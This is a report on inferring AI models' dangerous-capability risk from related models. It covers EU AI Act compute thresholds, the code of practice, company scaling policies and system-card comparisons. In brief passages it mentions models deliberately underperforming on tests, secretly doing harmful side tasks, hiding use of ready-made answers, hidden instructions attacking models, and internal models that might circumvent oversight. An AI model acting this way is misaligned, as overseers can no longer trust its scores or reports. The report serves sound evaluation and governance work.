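The model class must be narrow to be much help in detecting a faulty test. An evaluator who knew only that recent models average 50, give or take 20, would not find any of these scores surprising. The last row also assumes that the model is not far weaker than others in its class. If one prediction in 20 has a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 3, the probability of a fault at a score of 50 falls from 98% to about 70%. A surprising result is therefore a good reason to check the test, but not enough to justify discarding the result.

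The checks are often simple. Evaluators can look for empty answers, refusals and runs that hit a token limit, and they can run a reference model through the same setup. If the reference model used to score 75 and now scores 55, the setup has probably changed. If it scores 75 again, the new model may really be weak, though the setup might still suit the new model badly.

Predictions about single tasks can reveal faults that don't show in a total score. GPT-5.2's overall result on SWE-bench Verified may well have looked ordinary for a new frontier model. OpenAI noticed the contamination because it had expectations about particular tasks, and the model solved 31 that it should have failed.

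Comparing a model's test score with a prediction based on its class can't reveal an error that the whole class shares. If every model in a family underperforms on a biology test, whether deliberately or because of weak elicitation, the next model's low score will match expectations. Scores on other tests can help reveal the error, since a model that is strong at chemistry and general science but very weak at biology deserves a closer look. The gap may still have an innocent explanation, such as the developer removing dangerous material from the training data.

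### Checking only the surprises

Evaluators who use predictions this way can pull their measurements towards what they expected. Suppose the small model's true score is 63, the prediction is still 70, and each run has a random error of 4 points. An evaluator who distrusts anything below 65 repeats the test until the score reaches 65 and reports that score. This takes about three runs on average, and the reported score averages 67.6. If the developer then combines it with the prior, the estimate is 69.1, compared with 67.5 if the reported score were 63, because the prior has been counted twice. To avoid this, the evaluator should average all the runs and drop one only after finding a specific fault in it.

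Checking only some of the results for errors causes a similar bias. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that were too strict. METR's maintainers looked only at fixes that had passed, so they could find only tests that were too lenient. Each audit found real errors, but using only one of the audits to correct scores would move every score in the same direction.

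In tests for dangerous capabilities, the worst errors may be in results that match expectations. If a developer expects a small model to do badly on a biology test and it does, the developer has little reason to spend another week on better prompts. They would check an unexpectedly high score much more closely. Over many releases, the developer would correct errors that make models look dangerous and miss many that make them look safe.

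Developers may have fixed and rerun disappointing tests before publishing the scores. Because researchers check prediction methods against published scores, this could also make the methods appear more accurate than they are. Some of the agreement between predictions and scores would come from the developers' own expectations.

Medical researchers reduce this kind of bias by fixing the rules in advance, as Hong and colleagues did. They registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used AI, and the graders did not know this when they judged each task. AI evaluators could decide beforehand which results will trigger a check, and apply the same check to a random sample of the others. If an evaluator checks as few as 30 unsurprising results and finds no serious faults, the fault rate among such results is probably below 10%.

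## Written rules on which models need a full evaluation

A full evaluation for dangerous capabilities takes weeks of specialist work, so governments and AI companies have written rules on which models need one. Each rule is a prior about a class of models. It sorts models by something easy to find out, such as training compute or scores on a few quick tests, and presumes that those on one side of a line are capable enough to need a full evaluation. If the line is badly placed, a dangerous model skips the evaluation or specialists waste weeks on a harmless one.

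### The European compute presumption

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

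By the 6ND formula, a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed takes about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used about a sixtieth of that compute.

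Developers must make the estimate before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The law therefore classifies a model before it can be tested. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could be slightly above the threshold.

Later training counts towards the compute total, as does the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including examples it then discards. The total excludes the compute used to train the larger model in distillation and the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

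The exclusion for distillation can keep a model well below the threshold even when a much larger model wrote some of its training data. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters trains on 8 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by a private model with 500 billion parameters. The small model's own training takes about 10^24 operations. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the trillion generated tokens add another 10^24. The total is a fifth of the threshold, however much compute was used to train the larger model.

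Legislators expected the threshold to change. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it an "initial threshold", to be supplemented with benchmarks and adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold had not changed by 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. This is the Act's main way to cover capable models that needed little compute. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given lower priority to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document.

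Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore these rules. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not count as a systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk.

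The evidence can include benchmark results that the developer has only forecast, for example from a scaling law. A developer could therefore challenge a prediction based on compute alone with a more detailed one based on its own small models. The Commission will have to judge how accurate such forecasts are. The OLMo ladder's forecasts, for example, were within a point on one test and ten points off on another. The Commission also advises developers to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

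If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which could happen if further training made the model much stronger than forecast.

The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so the case for exempting any particular model gets stronger with time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4 as an example of a model above 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was the most advanced model of early 2023 but is now far behind the frontier. A new model with GPT-4's abilities and compute would trigger the presumption today, but its provider should be able to rebut it.

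### Comparison with an evaluated model

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and points developers to the code instead. Unlike following a formal standard, following the code gives developers no legal presumption that they have complied.

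*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a company may rely on an earlier model's evaluation. By default, a company that signs the code must assess four risks before release: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its own staff and qualified outsiders both evaluate the model, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most of these evaluations.

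The company can do less for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer released it before the code's publication in July 2025, or has put it through the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any others where the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
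3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The company foresees no way for the new model to cause the harm that differs materially from those it foresees for the reference model.
2. On every relevant light-weight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
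3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it greater.

The company must also leave a safety margin for missing information and measurement error when it judges the reference model's transparency and the last two of these conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

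The exemption mostly reduces outside scrutiny. The company does not have to hire independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid. The code therefore lets a company replace a long test with a short test and a prior, but not with a prior alone.

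The strictest condition is that no benchmark score may be higher than the reference model's. Suppose a small model is truly 3 points weaker than its reference on each of eight benchmarks, and every measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The small model will score lower on all eight only 29% of the time. If the company allows scores up to 2 points higher than the reference's, the model passes 73% of the time. But this allowance also raises the pass rate from 5% to 27% for a model that is 3 points stronger on one benchmark and 3 points weaker on the other seven.

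Samwald and colleagues don't put a number on "negligible", and the safety margin they require conflicts with allowing for random error in benchmark scores. A company can resolve this conflict by testing more. Running each benchmark four times halves the random error, and this takes little compute for light-weight benchmarks.

The comparison is weaker for propensities, and this weakness matters most for the risk of losing control. The code requires that the company know of no relevant difference in propensities, so a company that has barely looked for differences could meet this requirement.

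The provision for models released before July 2025 is also lenient, since such a model can be a reference even if it never had a full assessment. In practice this probably matters less each year, because a new model has to score no higher than the old one, and few developers would release a large model that weak.

The code's security rules use a similar comparison. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Here the reference model doesn't have to be safe, because a thief would gain little that wasn't already free.

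### Rules that companies set for themselves

Company rules deal more directly with developers that release many related models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model reached four times the *effective compute* of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a training run that uses it has twice the effective compute.

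A model can improve noticeably before a fourfold rise in compute triggers a new assessment. Under the Apple scaling formula with an exponent of 0.3, four times the compute would raise a benchmark score from 50% to almost 63%. The six-month limit catches improvements that nobody has converted into equivalent compute. But at the frontier's rate since 2023, METR's time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.6 in six months, and two models that far apart may not belong in the same class.

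Anthropic has since dropped the numbers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, the company assesses whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. This test can cover any kind of improvement, including kinds that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. It also gives the company more discretion, because outsiders can check a factor of four more easily than whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

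Separate rules determine when outside review is required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires an independent review of a risk report if the published report has large redactions and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. In April 2026, Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request such reviews.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

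To decide whether a model needs a full evaluation, Google looks at each version after a round of further training. It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the relevant level. The first step is a prediction from the model's class, which the short evaluations can correct.

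Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious capability levels. These should give a warning before a model can reach one of those levels between two full assessments, so each threshold has to be far enough below the level to cover the progress Google expects between assessments. If progress speeds up, the gap may become too small, and Google says it may then test more often or move the threshold.

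OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, decides which models to cover by their potential danger rather than by comparison with the previous model. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes to how people can use an existing model. It also covers updates and distilled models if their abilities rise unexpectedly.

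That last case shows why a prior needs some testing to support it. OpenAI can find an unexpected gain only if it has recorded what it expected and then measured the model. Its framework calls for automated tests as a first check, with more intensive work by experts where needed. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, also applies the company's risk assessments to some models that it uses only internally, because they might circumvent oversight.

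### Developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for small companies that may never build a model that needs weeks of testing. It presumes that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse if it scores below set thresholds on inexpensive benchmarks and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

One set of benchmarks covers general knowledge, maths and programming. Another covers dangerous fields, including questions about laboratory protocols and tests of how well the model finds security flaws. The model has to score below the limit on every benchmark. METR leaves the limits blank but advises setting them well below the scores of human experts and leading models. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and GPT-4o 57%.

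The second set matters because a model can be weak overall but strong in one field. The rule on training data addresses the most obvious cause. A small model trained on genetic sequences could be ordinary at programming but unusually good at biology, and a limit based only on general benchmarks would miss it.

Full evaluations begin once a model passes any of the limits. The developer repeats them for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. METR also allows a developer to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of another evaluated model. It asks developers to fit scaling laws to forecast how much compute a model would need to pass the limits, so that they can prepare in advance.

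METR's example limits are fixed at the frontier of early 2024, whereas the Commission's bar for "most advanced" rises with each new model. Many modest models now exceed the 2024 scores, so a template filled in with those scores becomes stricter over time. This is reasonable if the abilities of 2024's best models were close to dangerous, and wasteful if they were not.

### What each kind of trigger can detect

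The rules rely on two main signals, compute and benchmark scores, and they respond differently to different kinds of progress.

| Source of the improvement | Does the EU's compute total rise? | Do benchmark scores rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, though a small amount can bring a large gain | Yes |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Only by the new model's own training and the cost of any private data | Yes |
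| More computing time per answer | No | Only if testers allow the extra time |
| Better tools | No | Only if testers supply them |

More computing time when a model is used can make a large difference, even with the same training compute. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and a program can check each answer, ten independent attempts will solve it 89% of the time.

The code of practice partly makes up for this. A company must update its assessment if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change a model's capabilities. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish updating the assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also run quick evaluations at points it chooses in advance, and it can define these points by time, training compute or the computing time available for each answer. These later checks apply only to models the rules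 already cover, and coverage depends on compute.

Benchmark triggers can put a model on the wrong side of the limit because of poor elicitation or contamination. They also require a model that has already been built, so regulators can't use them to flag a training run that is still being planned.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it early and that outsiders can verify it. No other single measure has all of these advantages. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and want regulators to use it only to pick out models for closer examination. The safeguards a model needs would depend on the results.

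This argument is strongest when missed models are rare and false alarms are cheap. A notification and a set of benchmark results cost very little compared with a training run of 10^25 operations. The Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present, partly because smaller companies can estimate it easily.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against relying on fixed compute thresholds alone. Hooker points out that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Better data and later training can improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. Hooker also argues that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. The paper recommends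 thresholds that change with the range of models in use, combined with other indicators of risk.

All three authors reject compute as the only measure, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The authors disagree about whether compute is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. That depends on how often a model well below the compute threshold has abilities that warrant closer examination.

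DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and programming tests, though the later training added comparatively little compute. R1 was therefore close to the public frontier but below the threshold, and only designation by the Commission could have brought it under the stricter rules.

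One case doesn't show how often this happens, but there is reason to expect more cases. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued since the Act's publication in July 2024, a result that then took 10^25 operations, the threshold for the presumption, now takes about 8 × 10^23, or about a twelfth as many.

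The number of models above the threshold is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. By the end of 2028, many of the models above the fixed threshold will be far behind the frontier, and their developers will have to notify the Commission and either contest the classification or accept the extra duties.

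A fixed threshold is therefore becoming too low to single out the most advanced models and too high to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For the first purpose, it should rise as the largest training runs grow, but for the second it should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the ability is just as dangerous when it is no longer new. The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, so raising the threshold would fit the law's wording, but more models with a given dangerous ability would then fall below it.

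For that second purpose, a benchmark in each dangerous field that is inexpensive to run is a better filter than compute, if someone runs it on models below the compute threshold. METR's template includes this as a voluntary step for small developers. The AI Act doesn't require it, so a regulator may learn about a capable low-compute model only after its release. *Article 52* of the Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, which could help outsiders count needless classifications. Capable models that the rule misses are harder to count, because someone would have to evaluate the models it leaves out.

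## Releases that relied on another model's results

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models after basing part of the safety assessment on tests of another model. Anthropic usually applies a stronger model's results to a weaker one. OpenAI has sometimes done the reverse, which is riskier because the new model may have abilities that the tested one lacked.

### From Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5

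Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach its higher risk thresholds. The argument has three premises, the last of them unstated:

1. Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (help with developing new ones) or for autonomy (doing the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speeding it up).
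2. Sonnet 5.5 is no more capable than Opus 5.5.
3. If one model is below a threshold, any model that is no more capable is below it too.

For the second premise, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests and scored 167.93 on its capability index, compared with 169.12 for Opus 5.5. The gap is small enough that, if each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, there would be about a 29% chance that Sonnet 5.5 is really the stronger model.

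Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also scored close together on other tests. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at its highest effort setting. On GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,844 and Opus 5.5 scored 1,846. Sonnet 5.5 was two points behind on an outside index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

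A near tie is good enough if the stronger model is far below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 index points double a model's time horizon. If Anthropic's scale is similar and Sonnet 5.5 were really two points stronger, its horizon would be about a third longer than Opus 5.5's. That seems too small a difference to lift a model from far below the autonomy threshold to above it.

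The first premise rests partly on outside testing. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not aim to check any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. For biology, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found only modest differences. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

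Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 5.5 therefore depends on Opus 5.5, and its conclusion about Opus 5.5 depends partly on Mythos 5.1. Other releases in 2026 relied on similar comparisons. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5. (Fable and Mythos models with the same number are one model released with different safeguards.)

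| New model | Compared with | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Weaker on every automated test of AI research |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Not more capable overall |
| Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 | Similar in biology, equal or slightly stronger in AI research |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Weaker on most tests |
| Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5 | Weaker on most tests |

Small differences can add up over a series of comparisons. If each new model were one index point stronger than the last, the fifth would be five points stronger than the original reference, enough to double the time horizon. No single comparison would have shown much change. Testing some of the models thoroughly, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, limits this drift.

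### What Anthropic still tested

Anthropic also ran many tests on Sonnet 5.5 itself, including three automated tests related to known chemical and biological weapons, longer research tasks in biology, a test of secretly carrying out harmful side tasks, and several tests of honesty. The comparison with Opus 5.5 seems to have replaced some of the final judgement about thresholds more than the testing.

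Anthropic needed the direct tests for its decision to give Sonnet 5.5 the biological safeguards it had used for Opus 5, which are narrower than those for Opus 5.5. Being no better than Opus 5.5 is enough to show that Sonnet 5.5 is below a threshold, but justifying narrower safeguards requires evidence that it is clearly worse at dangerous biology, which a gap of 1.2 points on a general index can't provide.

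On the three automated biology tests, Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5. But it struggled with longer, open-ended research, and Anthropic estimated that its ability to help develop new weapons was well below Opus 5.5's. The case for narrower safeguards therefore depends heavily on the results from the longer tasks.

Anthropic would have seriously underestimated Sonnet 5.5 if it had predicted the model's abilities from earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 scored only 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 60 points below Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* reports that neither Sonnet 5 nor Sonnet 4.6 produced a working exploit in a test based on security flaws in the Firefox browser. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5's cybersecurity abilities as comparable to those of Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet with the kind of cyber safeguards that Anthropic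 had developed for its most capable models. Opus 5.5, released the same month, was a much better guide to Sonnet 5.5's abilities than Sonnet 5 was.

### Claude Haiku 5.5 and the RNA test

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on Claude Haiku 5.5, because the model was not at the frontier. It left out the tests with human experts and participants that it also uses for frontier models. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5.

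Leaving out the human tests probably mattered little for Anthropic's lower threshold, which covers help with making known weapons. Anthropic already treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting that threshold, so human tests could only have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 doesn't meet the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, because it is weaker than Opus 5 and much weaker than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and those models don't meet it either.

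The rankings behind this conclusion are rough. Anthropic placed Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. But in its assessment of Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic had rated Sonnet 5.5 as similar to Opus 5 or weaker. The inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion, because Anthropic judged all these models to be below the threshold.

Even so, Haiku 5.5 had beaten Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting RNA properties, in one part of one biology test. This could be partly chance. If a weaker model has a 7% chance of scoring higher on any one part of a test, it has about a 77% chance of doing so at least once in 20 parts. But pure luck is less likely here because Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger models.

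If the result is real, a model can be weaker overall and still be better at a particular dangerous skill, so Anthropic can't use a general index alone to rule out every such skill. The result does not show that Haiku 5.5 is close to the higher threshold, because developing a weapon takes many skills, and the model struggled with longer research tasks and with designing new RNA sequences.

Suppose a project has three stages: predicting properties, designing a sequence and planning the experiments. If a large model succeeds at them 60%, 50% and 50% of the time, it completes the whole project 15% of the time. A small model with success rates of 80%, 20% and 30% completes it about 5% of the time, despite being better at prediction. Comparing the models one at a time would miss that someone who used the small model for prediction and the large one for the rest would succeed 20% of the time.

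The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a clearer reversal in cybersecurity. OpenAI had its models attempt five simulated attacks on computer networks, 30 times each. Without hints, the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice. With hints, the smaller model was also the first to solve an attack on a simulated online shop. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model usually stopped trying sooner. Both models were still below OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk, so inferring the smaller model's risk level from the larger model's results would have given the right answer, even though the smaller model did better.

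### Honesty and refusals

For *alignment risk*, the risk that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 separately instead of relying on the comparison with Opus 5.5. In its summary for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns that "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk". It rated the risk low for both models.

The honesty results support this caution, because knowing that Opus 5.5 is slightly more capable would not have helped anyone predict them. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Opus 5.5 on MASK but worse on most kinds of misleading behaviour in simulated sessions. In programming tasks where a ready-made answer was within reach, Sonnet 5.5 was slightly less likely to use the answer without telling the user. The two models were about equally likely to admit to hidden changes in code, which Sonnet 5.5 did 96.2% of the time.

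Refusals of harmful requests don't follow capability either. In the table, Haiku 5.5 is the weakest model overall.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |

The coding test had only 61 harmful requests, each run 10 times, so the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 amounts to fewer than three requests and could be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from 2025, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had a significantly lower rate of misbehaviour than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, as The Decoder reported. But larger models sometimes do better. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5.

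A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5* says that Sonnet 5 had a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviour than Sonnet 4.6. Yet Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. One likely reason is that a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave.

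Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as some evidence about the propensities of newer ones, and argues that this experience makes severe hidden misalignment in them unlikely. The report also uses direct alignment tests of the models it covers, and acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026; SOTA means "state of the art") argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and reports finding no public safety tests of it.

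As evidence, they compared Pro's published scores with those of its main competitors. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Pro scored 58.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 53.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%. These scores show that Pro was very capable, but they don't show how much it differed from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had tested. If the difference was small, the system card for Thinking would have been a good guide to Pro.

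The critics had some evidence from an earlier pair of models that the difference could be larger. They had accidentally spent $6,000 running a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed a large improvement. GPT-5.2 Pro without tools answered questions on scientific figures about as well as Opus 4.6 did with tools. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 Pro without its own system card.

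Mahajan and the co-author thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests, also applied to it. They objected more to the precedent and to the missing test results for the strongest system, without which outside researchers could underestimate how close AI was to a dangerous level of capability.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought Pro probably used the same parameters as Thinking, with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The commenter suggested that OpenAI believed the safety tests of the underlying model should already account for any software a user might build around it. A user could partly imitate Pro by asking Thinking the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. Another commenter replied that testers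 should measure the complete system, since that is what people use.

The critics corrected their post to say that Pro was probably not a separate model and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They kept their recommendations, because the complete system could still be meaningfully more capable than the model inside it.

Whether tests of Thinking also cover Pro depends on how the testers score them. In its GPT-5 cybersecurity tests, OpenAI measured the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. Software that only picks one of 12 attempts can't succeed more often than that, and it will succeed less often if it sometimes picks a failed attempt over a successful one. A test that grades a single answer to each question sets no such upper limit, so Pro could score well above Thinking.

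### When OpenAI tested the Pro version

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-pro, a version of gpt-5-thinking that ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking's safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not rerun most of the tests. It ran its biology tests on the Pro version, however, because extra computing time could raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability.

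Suppose extra computing time adds 5 points to a model's biology score on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the base model is 20 points below the threshold, the Pro version has about one chance in 740 of reaching it. If the base model is 6 points below, the chance is 42%. Testing the Pro version is far more valuable in the second case, even though the expected gain is the same.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, with or without extra computing time. Both versions therefore got stronger safeguards, even though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe harm.

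OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) already treats the base model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. If the same safeguards covered Pro, testing Pro could have changed them only by showing that it had reached a still higher level. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI judged that Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold, so Pro could be somewhat stronger and still fall below it. It was therefore probably reasonable for OpenAI to rely on Thinking's results, though it could have explained this decision when it released Pro.

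OpenAI explained its approach with the next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with more parallel computing time. OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's safety results for both, and tested Pro separately where the extra computing could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This explanation answers the complaint that readers couldn't tell what Pro was or why OpenAI had not tested it fully, but OpenAI still decides which differences are material.

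### Tests of an earlier version of o1

The system card for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, raised a harder problem because the released model had more training than the one tested. Some of o1's results looked worse than those of its predecessor, o1-preview. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon explained that OpenAI had run its tests for severe risks on an earlier version of o1, which was worse at following instructions, and described the released version as better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

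Roon also said that these tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their capabilities. Mowshowitz objected that testing a weaker version can't provide that assurance. The results give a lower bound on what the released model can do, while a safety decision needs an upper bound. Because of weak elicitation, the tests may have underestimated even the earlier version.

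OpenAI's inference about o1 was less secure than its later inferences about Pro versions. A Pro version makes more attempts with the same model, which has a limited effect that testers can estimate by running the model many times. The final o1 had received further training, which can change what a model knows and how well it uses tools, so repeated runs of the earlier version won't reveal the final version's abilities. OpenAI could have supported its inference by showing that the earlier version was far below every threshold and that later training had added little. Rerunning a few of the tests on the final model would have helped to show the effect of that training.

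Mowshowitz did not expect o1 to be above OpenAI's High threshold in any area, but thought it might have deserved a Medium rating in more areas than OpenAI gave it. He worried more that the same mistakes could later lead OpenAI to classify a High-capability model as Medium.

### Whether later tests proved an inference wrong

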